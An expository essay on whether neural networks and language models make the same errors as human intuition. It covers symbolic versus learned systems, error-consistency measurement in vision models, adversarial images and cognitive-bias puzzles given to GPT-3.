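# Whether learned systems make the same unexplained errors as human intuition, and what follows for explaining their decisions

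## Rules, learned weights and intuition: the argument stated

Some artificial intelligence (AI) programs apply rules that a programmer wrote. Others, including neural networks, calculate an answer from many numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the answers were mostly right. People also seem to make many judgements without stated rules. They can recognise a friend's walk, or sense that a sentence sounds wrong, without being able to list the steps that led them there. A common argument based on this resemblance is that neural networks and human intuition make the same sort of unexplained errors, and that neither can show the reasons for a single decision. On this view, neural networks also predict best, so the most accurate systems are bound to be the hardest to explain. The argument matters in practice because banks, hospitals and employers use such systems to make decisions about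 people, who may want to know the reasons.

### Two ways to decide on a loan

Suppose a bank decides loan applications by three written rules. It refuses anyone whose debt repayments take more than 40 per cent of income, and anyone who missed more than two payments in the past year. Of the rest, it approves those who have held their job for at least a year. A program that applies these rules is a *symbolic system*, meaning that it reaches answers by applying explicit rules to symbols a person can read. If an applicant spends half her income on debt repayments, missed one payment last year and has worked eight years in the same job, the program refuses her under the repayment rule, and a clerk can tell her that this is the reason.

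A small neural network could take the same facts as numbers: 0.5 for the share of income, 1 for the missed payment, and 0.8 for eight years of work counted in decades. Between these inputs and the output sit two *units*. Each unit multiplies every input by a number of its own, called a *weight*, and adds up the results. Suppose unit A has the weights 2, 1 and −1, and unit B has −1, −0.5 and 3. Then:

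- A: (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 1) − (1 × 0.8) = 1.2
- B: −(1 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 1) + (3 × 0.8) = 1.4

Each unit then applies a nonlinear step, passing on its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here both sums are positive, so 1.2 and 1.4 go to the output, which weights them by −1.5 and 1 and adds them to get −0.4. An S-shaped function converts this into a number between 0 and 1, here 0.40, which the bank treats as a 40 per cent chance of repayment. The bank lends only above 50 per cent, so it refuses her. Without the nonlinear step, the layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and the network could not represent, for example, that a long job history counts for more when debts are high.

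The network also refuses her, but no single fact decides the outcome. If she had worked in the job for ten years instead of eight, with the same debts and missed payment, her score would have been 0.62 and she would have got the loan. Under the written rules, she would have been refused however long she had worked there.

In a working system, the weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them using the files of past borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows. Suppose one of those borrowers had exactly this applicant's figures and repaid. The output should have been close to 1 but was 0.40, an error of 0.60. For each weight, calculus shows which way a small change would reduce the error and how strongly. The training procedure then moves every weight a little in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, the two output weights go from −1.5 to −1.43 and from 1 to 1.08, and those changes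 alone raise this borrower's score to 0.45. The same calculation works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to adjust the weights further from the output, which is why it is called *backpropagation*. After many thousands of such steps, the bank has eight weights that together predict repayment fairly well, but no single weight is a statement about debt.

A model whose behaviour is determined by numbers fitted to data, rather than by written rules, is called a *learned system*, or *sub-symbolic* in older writing. A *statistical model* is any formula that relates inputs to an outcome using quantities estimated from data. Large neural networks are statistical models, but so are scorecards that anyone can read, such as one that adds a few points for each year of employment.

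Symbolic systems differ from learned ones because a person can read their parts and rules, not because they use logic instead of numbers. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) call it a long-standing misconception that symbolic models must be serial, logical and non-numerical. They point to the semantic networks of the 1970s, which linked readable concepts but let activation spread among them in parallel.

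*Intuition* means a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without steps the person can report. Choi (2022) describes it as effortless and subconscious, and as the source of snap judgements about what led up to a scene or what the people in it intend.

### Where the comparison came from

Both kinds of program go back to the 1950s. By 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the Rand Corporation, had concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for features of the world as well as for numbers, and that a program's rules could represent how those features relate. Frank Rosenblatt thought intelligent behaviour would be too hard to write down as rules, so he built the perceptron, a device that learned from examples to tell patterns apart. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, recount how researchers using the symbolic approach then took nearly all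 the money and posts. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a single-layer perceptron could compute, and gave readers the impression that deeper networks were not worth pursuing either. Neural networks came back into favour only in the 1980s.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked symbolic AI since the 1960s, later together with his brother Stuart, an engineer. Their case rests on a distinction between knowing-that, which is knowledge a person can state as facts and rules, and knowing-how, which is the skill of knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. Their example is a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years. The child may just learn to recognise typical cases and respond in typical ways, without holding a theory of how matter behaves. If common sense is skill of this sort, there is no underlying theory for a programmer to write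 out as rules. Symbolic AI had been stuck on the problem of common sense for a decade or more, and the brothers took this as a sign that they were right. It did not prove them right, because, as Alan Turing had warned in 1950, failing to find laws of behaviour does not show that there are none.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the comparison its technical form in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), a defence of neural networks as models of the mind. He divides mental work between two imagined machines. The *conscious rule interpreter* follows instructions that a culture can put into words, such as laws, recipes and the physics a novice learns from a textbook. The advantage of such knowledge is that different people can apply it and check one another's results. The *intuitive processor* does nearly everything else, including perception, fluent speech, practised movement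 and an expert's hunches.

Cognitive scientists had mostly assumed that the intuitive processor also runs rules, only unconsciously and fast. Smolensky proposed that it is a network, and that it can't be described completely and exactly in the concepts people use to talk about a task. A concept in such a network is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The pattern for coffee changes with its surroundings, so that coffee in a cup brings in features, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, that are absent for coffee in a can.

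The network's knowledge takes the form of what Smolensky calls soft constraints. Someone who knows the hard rule "if p, then q" and also knows p can conclude q and ignore everything else. A positive connection from one unit to another doesn't justify that conclusion, because other connections may outweigh it. Smolensky illustrates the difference with a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistor increases. The network has many units that each stand for a permitted combination of changes in current, voltage and resistance, but nobody entered Ohm's law as a rule. With a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always settles on the answer the law requires, so from the outside it looks like a program with the laws of physics written into it. If the information it receives is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints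 as it can and breaks the law where it must.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and a champion of logic, wrote a commentary on the article. In his draft, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), he found a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to explore, but thought it somewhat implausible that the networks of the day would model it. His own research pursued the opposite guess, that even creativity can be programmed with symbols. His main complaint was about what networks could represent. One well-known network held 40 features of rooms and, given a room with a ceiling and an oven, inferred that it had a coffee cup and no fireplace. Each feature described a single room, but a butler's pantry is defined by its place between the kitchen and the dining room. McCarthy thought that handling it might require building a new network and throwing the old one away.

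The commentary as printed beside Smolensky's article adds a second case. A network called NETtalk had adjusted 20,000 weights to turn written English into speech. An English speaker who is told that Q in Chinese names stands for a "ch" sound can use the fact at once, which can hardly involve retuning thousands of connections. Smolensky granted that the complaint about representation seemed justified, and attributed the problem to the immaturity of the field. He answered that the rule interpreter handles the Chinese names at first, slowly and with conscious effort, and that the intuitive processor takes over after practice.

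McCarthy's examples are now weak objections to neural networks in general, because a current language model can answer questions about which room lies between which, and can apply a rule typed into its prompt with no change to its weights. Smolensky's reply has held up better, and it limits the comparison between learned systems and intuition. In his account, people switch between intuition and stated rules, so a system that resembles intuition resembles only part of human judgement.

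### The argument in four claims

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Learned systems and intuition both combine many weak cues without explicit rules.
2. So they err in similar ways.
3. Neither can show the reasons for a single judgement.
4. The systems that predict best are of this kind.

Cases like the loan network make claim 3 appealing, because a customer could read all eight weights and still not have what she would call a reason. Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships. A few of its units corresponded roughly to features people use, such as generation or nationality, but most did not correspond to any such feature. Psychologists have also found that people's reports of their own reasons are often unreliable.

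The evidence for claim 4 comes from the past decade. Lappin (2025) writes that transformers, the networks behind language models, define the state of the art in most applications and "have all but displaced symbolic systems", which are programs made of hand-written rules. Claim 4 also requires that large networks outperform small statistical models that a person can read, which is a separate question.

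People who accept all four claims draw opposite conclusions from them. One camp wants to keep symbolic methods, alone or combined with networks, so that people can inspect the reasoning. Its best-known voice is Noam Chomsky, who doubts that a statistical model's success explains anything. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, takes a milder position. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he stands by an earlier statement that the most powerful systems use deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) as one element among several, alongside techniques such as deductive reasoning. The other camp would accept opaque systems just as society already accepts opaque experts. A hospital judges an experienced radiologist by her training and record, without asking her to prove that a shadow is a tumour, and gets a second opinion when the stakes are high.

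These conclusions depend on different parts of the argument. The case for symbols requires claim 3 and the assumption that adequate rules exist for the task. Nobody has managed to write such rules for recognising a face. The comparison with experts depends heavily on claim 2. Hospitals designed their safeguards around human mistakes, and a colleague's second opinion helps because colleagues know roughly where a radiologist is likely to go wrong. If a model makes errors that no person would, those safeguards may miss them.

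### How far the first claim holds

For neural networks, claim 1 is close to true by construction. Smolensky describes a large class of networks in which every unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms it with a nonlinear function, as the loan network does. These networks work "without explicit rules" only in the sense that they have no rules stated in the terms of the task, such as debt and income. Their arithmetic is explicit, and any digital computer that runs a network is following a program. Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields, in another of the printed commentaries, went further and argued that the whole dispute is about how theorists interpret a machine's behaviour and has nothing to do with its architecture.

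The cues also don't have to be many or weak. If missed payments have a weight of −50 at the output, the loan network will refuse practically everyone who missed one, as a hard rule would. The circuit network has only soft constraints, but together they make it obey Ohm's law strictly whenever the question is well posed. Claim 1 therefore describes a mechanism that does not determine how the system will behave.

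The claim about human intuition is less secure. Intuition by definition doesn't use conscious rules, but it could still use unconscious ones. An expert might have practised textbook rules until they ran too fast to notice, and some psychologists did model the growth of skill this way. Smolensky says that he is formulating the alternative, not arguing for it. He reports that his colleagues had given up on unconscious rules because programs built on that idea were brittle, experts' knowledge was hard to put into rules, and the idea had explained almost nothing about the brain. He calls the preference for networks a hunch, with a serious empirical test at least a decade away. The later success of learned systems proved that a machine can do these tasks without written rules, but not that people do them that way.

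Direct evidence was thin and came mostly from perception. The physiologist Walter Freeman, commenting on the article, reported that his recordings from the brains of small trained mammals fitted Smolensky's picture, since a meaningful odour appeared as a pattern of activity over many units. Smolensky accepted Freeman's complaint that network models had dwelt too much on systems that settle into a simple steady state, but remarked that Freeman would find some of his own bolder conclusions harder to accept if he were modelling language instead of smell in rabbits. Resistance was strongest over language. Alan Prince and Steven Pinker discussed the child who says "goed" and later "went", which Smolensky's side read as a sign of soft, context-sensitive learning. They answered that a general rule that adds "-ed" and a special rule for "go" produce the same behaviour, given a principle that the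 special rule overrides the general one. Claim 1 is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about people, better supported for recognising things than for speaking or deliberating.

Even if it is true of both, claim 2 does not follow. Two banks could train networks of the same design on the same files, in which nearly everyone with a long job history also had small debts. One network might rely on job history and the other on debts, depending on the random numbers they started from. Both would fit the past borrowers equally well, and both would work by weighted sums. But they would disagree about an applicant with a long job history and large debts, so at least one would be wrong about her. Since two networks of the same design can differ like this, a shared style of processing does not guarantee that a network and a person will fail on the same cases. At most, it might lead us to expect a common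 pattern, such as the circuit network's tendency to get gradually worse, rather than collapse, as time runs short.

A trained network has to *generalise*, that is, to treat new inputs of the same type in the same way. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who did much to link networks with know-how, asked what counts as the same type. When a network gives a bizarre answer, its designer says that it failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it had been using a different definition of the type all along. Intelligence tests that ask for the next number in a series are ambiguous in the same way. After 1, 2, 4, a person may write 8, because the numbers double, or 7, because the gaps grow by one. Such a test works only because most people share a sense of which continuation is natural.

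The brothers thought a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share that sense, and human needs, emotions and a humanlike body too if it was to learn from its own experience. Sharing human errors probably requires less. People and networks would fail on the same cases if they relied on the same cues to a similar degree, however each came to do so. Training on human decisions is one way this could happen, even if the network processed those cases in an entirely different way. If the bank had fitted the weights to its loan officers' past verdicts instead of actual repayments, the network would have learned the officers' mistakes along with their skill.

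## What counts as the same error, and whether image models fail where people fail

Images are the best way to test claim 2, that learned systems and intuition err in similar ways. A person who sees a picture for a fifth of a second can usually name the object in it by intuition, and a network can classify the same picture. The result of the comparison depends on what counts as the same error.

### Four ways for errors to match

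A person and a network can make the same error in four senses. Suppose each sorts a few hundred pictures into sixteen kinds of object. If both get one picture of a cat wrong, they have *failed on the same item*. If both call that cat a dog, they have also *given the same wrong answer*. If both miss more cats than cars, though not necessarily the same cats, they show *the same statistical tendency*, which is a looser resemblance. Their errors may also have *the same cause*. For example, both may judge by outline and be misled by the outline of a curled-up cat.

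Failing on the same items doesn't prove a shared cause, because some pictures are so dark or badly cropped that any observer would fail. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) illustrate the point in *Beyond accuracy* with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce identical outputs but use different steps. Giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't prove one either. A person might call a cat a dog because of its muzzle, while a network might do so because the photograph shows a lawn and most lawns in its training data had dogs on them.

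Models and people can find the same images hard without judging them in the same way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models the portraits that 1,667 adults had judged as real or AI-made in an earlier experiment. The adults correctly identified 80 per cent of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 89 per cent of the Imagen 3 portraits, and 15 of the 19 models also found the ChatGPT-4o portraits harder. But the models had biases that the adults, taken together, did not. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87 per cent of the images and so rejected most of the real photographs, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly everything as real. The shared ranking probably reflects how good the two image generators are, and reveals little about how people or models detect AI-made portraits.

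To find out what causes errors, researchers have to change something and see whether the errors change too. Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025) did this with bar charts in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*. They trained 800 networks to estimate the height of one bar as a percentage of another, controlled which ratios each network saw in training, and compared the results with those of 113 people. The networks could be more accurate than people, and their errors depended on how far a test ratio was from the ratios in the training set. People judge bars better when the bars share a baseline than when they float, but this made little difference to the networks. A person and a network could therefore misread the same chart for unrelated reasons.

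### Measuring shared failures

Most of the evidence is about whether models and people fail on the same items. The standard measure is *error consistency*, written κ (kappa), which Geirhos and colleagues adapted from a statistic psychologists use to compare two raters. It is calculated from a record of which items each observer got right and wrong.

Simply counting how often the two records agree would be misleading, since two observers who are nearly always right will agree nearly always, even if their few errors are unrelated. So κ subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If one observer is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their errors are independent, both are right on a share pq of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected agreement is the sum of the two, and

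κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means the observers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. Negative values mean they tend to fail on different ones.

Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 pictures right. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 pictures, with both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. They share three times as many failures as chance would produce, although each also fails on 8 pictures that the other gets right. Because κ is calculated only from whether each answer was right or wrong, it doesn't distinguish a case where both observers called a cat a dog from one where one of them called it an oven.

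Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found a more intuitive reading of κ. If the second observer copies the first observer's result on a randomly chosen half of the pictures and works independently, at 80 per cent accuracy, on the rest, the copied half contains 10 shared failures and the independent half contains 2 more by chance. The total is 12, as in the example. Klein and colleagues proved that whenever two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the probability of copying. Even if no copying takes place, a κ of 0.07 is what one would see if a model took one result in fourteen from a person and got the rest on its own.

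When two observers differ in accuracy, the maximum κ is lower. If one is right on 95 of 100 pictures and the other on 80, the expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. They agree most when the 5 pictures the better observer gets wrong are among the 20 the other gets wrong, which gives agreement on 85 pictures. So κ can't exceed (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35, even when the better observer makes no error that the other avoids. κ is 0 if only the better observer is perfect, and undefined if both are. A model can therefore seem less human just because it has become more accurate.

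To avoid this, Klein and colleagues would ideally use images that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the copying probability whatever the model's accuracy. In practice they recommend an accuracy of about 75 per cent, partly because participants get discouraged when a task is too hard. They also recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. In their simulations, 400 trials left a margin of uncertainty about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines that earlier experiments had reported.

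People don't all fail on exactly the same items, so the usual benchmark is the average κ between pairs of people, known as the *human-human ceiling*.

A model well below that ceiling probably works differently from people, since two observers who use the same method should have trouble with the same pictures. But a tired participant makes slips that nobody else shares, and these lower κ even when the method is the same. Among ten people who named the same silhouettes, κ between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

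### From near-chance overlap to parity on silhouettes

In the first tests, networks' errors were almost unrelated to people's. Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with *convolutional* networks, which pass small filters across an image. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of sixteen categories. In one experiment, 1,280 images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was also 0.07 for CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, and 0.08 for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

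The networks did fail like one another. κ was 0.71 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, and the highest value in the comparison, 0.79, was between two networks with 18 and 121 layers. These networks largely agreed after training on the same photographs despite their very different designs, whereas the two banks' networks in the previous section could disagree even with the same design. The training data may therefore matter more than the architecture, but the experiment didn't separate the two influences, and all of the image networks were convolutional (CORnet-S with added feedback connections).

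In 2021 Geirhos and a larger group extended the test to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image, and their benchmark, model-vs-human, became the standard one. Klein and colleagues later resampled its trials thousands of times to see how much each κ would vary. People still agreed with each other more than with any model. The ranking of models was much less certain, because each model's margin of uncertainty overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that uses the same human data, any of the top ten models could have ranked second. In many model-human pairs, the model and the person also had very different accuracies, which was not true of pairs of people, so part of the gap came from the formula for κ, and the gap's exact size is less certain than its existence.

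Networks have become better at recognizing altered images, but their errors still differ from people's. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and collected 11,400 trials from 19 people. They used six distortions too artificial to appear often even in training data collected from the whole web. One rebuilt a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, and another covered it with stickers. The best model performed about as well as the best person on three of the distortions, including the mosaics, and far better on the other three, including the stickers. But κ between models and people was still between 0 and 0.4, the same range as for older models.

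Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by strategies people don't use, probably including background cues. That is plausible, but the κ values are weaker evidence for it when a model is much more accurate than people, because the formula then forces κ down.

Part of the difference comes from what people and models receive as input. The human eye and early visual processing lose fine detail, especially when an image appears only briefly, whereas a model gets every pixel. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images before passing them to a model trained on captioned images, and changed nothing else. On the model-vs-human images, the model's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. The amount of blur that worked best was close to the loss of detail in human vision at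 200 milliseconds. An algorithm that searched for the best possible filter also found one that mostly removed fine detail, and κ reached 0.38.

This comes closer to evidence about causes than any κ on its own, because the researchers changed one suspected cause and the model's errors became more like people's. But the rise in κ could also have come from matching accuracies, since κ tends to be highest when accuracies match and blurring cut the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, exactly the human figure. That can't easily explain the whole rise, because the maximum possible κ at accuracies of 78 and 72 per cent is still about 0.84. These accuracies are averages, however, and the gap may be larger in individual experiments.

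Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the same human data to compare models at different levels of difficulty. Because there is no obvious way to equate amounts of blur and noise, they ranked 65 conditions by how far each reduced human accuracy. They also excluded conditions in which people were only guessing, which earlier comparisons had often averaged together with milder ones. On mildly difficult images, convolutional networks failed more like people than *vision transformers* did, which relate patches from all over an image. On severely degraded images, the transformers were closer to people, and for some distortions the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero. Models trained on images together with text resembled people most consistently, but none approached the level of agreement between people.

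Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong category. On mildly difficult images, several models agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, so some images lead people and models to the same wrong answer. This measure often gave a different result from the measure of whether observers failed on the same images. With low-contrast images, people largely failed on the same ones but gave scattered wrong answers. With one of the other distortions, they failed on different images but tended to give the same wrong answer when they failed on the same one.

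Of these tests, the most recent silhouette test is the only one in which any model reached the ceiling. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 solid black silhouettes from the early experiments, for which ten people's answers were public. The people averaged 72 per cent correct, and 34 of the models did better. Four of them reached the human-human ceiling of κ = 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The other 30 had a median κ of 78 per cent of the ceiling.

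Accuracy was a poor guide to which models failed like people. The image model SigLIP named 84 per cent of the silhouettes correctly and had a κ of 0.37, while its older relative CLIP named 75 per cent and had a κ of 0.45. Newer versions weren't reliably closer to people. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 0.33. Athreya and Malladi show that κ can also be written as a rescaled covariance between a model's successes and the share of people who succeed on each image, so it measures whether the model tends to fail on the images that people find hard. Claude Opus 4.6's successes correlated at 0.81 with that share, and SigLIP's at 0.53.

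### Why the studies disagree about the ceiling

Xu and colleagues found that none of the models they tested came close to the ceiling, but Athreya and Malladi found four that reached it. Both findings can be right, since the two studies used different models and different images. The four that reached the ceiling are large commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Xu and colleagues tested convolutional networks, transformers and fairly early models trained on images with text, such as CLIP.

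The choice of images probably matters at least as much. Even CLIP reached 93 per cent of the ceiling on silhouettes, while the closely related model that Wolff and colleagues used reached only about 65 per cent, before blurring, on the wide mix of distortions in model-vs-human. Silhouettes have no texture, colour or background, so they lack most of the cues that a network might use and a person wouldn't. In 2020, silhouettes were also the only one of four image sets on which more accurate networks failed more like people.

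The ceiling is also an average, not an upper limit. Wolff and colleagues calculated that some pattern of right and wrong answers on model-vs-human would have a κ of 0.674 with the human participants, well above the 0.43 between people. This is possible because each person makes some mistakes that nobody else makes. An observer that failed only on the images people commonly find difficult would agree with each person more than people agree with each other. Athreya and Malladi checked for this by scoring each of their ten people against the other nine. The highest value was 0.616, so the best model's 0.589 is within the human range.

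Eighty images is also far fewer than the thousand that Klein and colleagues asked for. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling, so its result is best read as rough parity. Some of the sharp differences between versions of the same model may be noise.

Newer tests that go beyond naming an object still show clear gaps between models and people. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared them on questions about pictures and varied how people viewed the pictures. Agreement (κ) between a model and people in any one viewing condition reached about 0.4 at best, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the rest when participants knew what to look for. Human errors also depend on viewing conditions, and one model's errors overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the picture. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), the best model came within one percentage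 point of human accuracy at physical reasoning about videos, but κ was 0.91 between people, 0.80 between models and 0.48 between models and people.

| Study | Task | κ, models and people | κ, between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Objects with conflicting shape and texture | 0.07 to 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Wolff and colleagues | Objects under many distortions | 0.28, or 0.38 with the best filter | 0.43 |
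| Athreya and Malladi | Silhouettes | 0.59 for the best model | 0.49 |
| *HumanVQA* | Questions about pictures | about 0.4 at best | 0.63 |
| *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* | Physical reasoning about videos | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some studies used one person as the human reference and others used the average or majority of a group. The comparison within each row is still informative, and only silhouettes show parity.

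Some of the remaining differences are visible without statistics. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested people and 18 models on short tasks and found that counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest kinds for people and among the hardest for models. Models solved 96 per cent of the visual tasks that three out of four people had solved, but only 81 per cent of those that all four had solved. The set was small, so this reversal may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that models find the same tasks easy as people do. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared scene descriptions by models from across a decade and found that recent models overlook, misname and invent objects much less often than earlier ones. The one kind of error that remains common suggests that models sometimes base a description on different parts of the image than people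 do.

### Adversarial images

The best-known errors that models make and people don't are on *adversarial images*, pictures with tiny alterations that change a model's answer. A network may correctly classify a photograph of a bear but label it a truck after changes that look like faint noise, even though people still see a bear.

Attackers make such images with the same kind of calculation that trains a network, but they keep the weights fixed and work out which way to move each pixel to make "truck" more likely. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large shift in the network's weighted sums. Attackers usually limit the change to any one number, often to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An image that fools one network often fools others with a different design or different training data. One explanation is that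 networks rely on patterns that predict the right label in their training data but that people hardly use.

Several experiments have tested whether people are immune to images that fool machines. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to a wide range of these images, including altered photographs, 3D objects and patterns that look like television static. They took this as evidence that people and machines can associate some of the same features with a label. But anticipating a machine's error isn't the same as making it, since a person may guess that a machine would call a yellow and black pattern a school bus and still not mistake the pattern for one.

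*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak and varied greatly between participants and between images. The agreement that did occur seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the short list of answers offered. It depended on which images and answer options the experimenters chose, and it dropped almost to chance when these factors were controlled.

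Many of those fooling images looked obviously strange. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) instead used ordinary photographs with changes that people would dismiss as noise. In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw an altered picture, such as a dog that networks would classify as a cat, and had to choose between the two labels. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same pattern added upside down, which keeps the amount of noise the same but mostly stops the pattern from fooling networks. People made more errors with the working pattern, by between 4 and 9 percentage points. The changes may simply have obscured an important part of the pictured object. They were also larger than those in a typical attack.

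Further experiments avoided both problems by letting people look for as long as they liked at two altered versions of one photograph. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. Participants chose which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. An omelette resembles neither, so the obvious content of the picture couldn't determine their choice. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people picked the version altered towards the named category 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the images picked it 85 per cent of the time. The effect on people was small but reliable across several hundred participants, and it grew with the size of the changes.

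The same faint pattern pushes people and networks in the same direction, but it changes the network's answer and has little effect on the person's. In the terms used above, this is a shared tendency, not a shared failure. When participants only had to name what was in an altered picture, they made few errors, even with much larger changes.

Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for the cause. Both convolutional networks and transformers produced images that swayed people, but transformers have little structural resemblance to the visual system, so a brain-like architecture can't be the main reason. The researchers think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. When people chose between the two kinds of altered image, they tended to pick the transformer's as more like the target category. The transformer's changes followed the edges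 of objects more closely, and people preferred images whose changes had stronger edges. This fits the evidence that people rely heavily on shape, but it is a correlation, so the edges may not be what swayed them.

Later work suggests that pictures designed to confuse a model can also affect what people see. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used an image generator to make natural-looking pictures on the border between two of a network's categories, and found that these also influenced people's choices. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined a classifier that combines answers from several resolutions of the same image and is harder to fool than most. When an attack within the usual limit did succeed, the altered picture quite often looked different to people too, though this was an informal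 observation with no measured rate. If it holds up, people looking at the same pictures might also make some of the errors that benchmarks record as machine failures.

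## Whether language models fall for human fallacies

Psychologists have spent five decades collecting questions to which most people give the same wrong answer. These questions test claim 2 more sharply than blurred photographs do. If a *language model*, a network that learned to predict the next word of a text, gives that same wrong answer, the match is unlikely to be chance. But it could come either from shared habits of reasoning or from the model having read what people write.

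### Two questions that mislead people

In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. If the ball costs b dollars, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. People who answer 10 cents have replaced the question with an easier one, $1.10 minus $1.00. The problem is one of three short puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily someone checks a first answer.

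The cab problem concerns a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A cab causes an accident, and a witness who gets colours right 80 per cent of the time reports that it was blue. In 100 such accidents, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue cabs and 17 of the 85 green cabs blue, so only 12 of the 29 reports of a blue cab, or about 41 per cent, would be right. Many people instead put the chance that the cab was blue at 80 per cent. Psychologists call this mistake *base-rate neglect*, because people ignore how common each colour is.

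### Human slips appear, then fade

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on twelve scenarios from famous experiments. GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test. It also committed the *conjunction fallacy*: after reading about Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, it judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. It came close to the correct answer on the cab problem. It got six scenarios right, and its other six answers were mistakes that people commonly make.

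This apparent close match depends on a generous definition of a human-like answer, which included correct answers to questions that most people get wrong. In one scenario, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which is right, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. The scenarios were also so well known that they and their solutions were probably in GPT-3's training text.

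Small changes to the problems produced stranger answers. When Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that the cab was black, in a city with only green and blue cabs, GPT-3 answered 20 per cent. When they listed the four cards in a different order, it chose A and K. When they wrote that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, it still priced the ball at 10 cents. Binz and Schulz classed such answers as unlike human mistakes. They are surely right about the black cab, but the bat is less certain. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer two without noticing that it was Noah, and they might miss the second "bat" in the same way.

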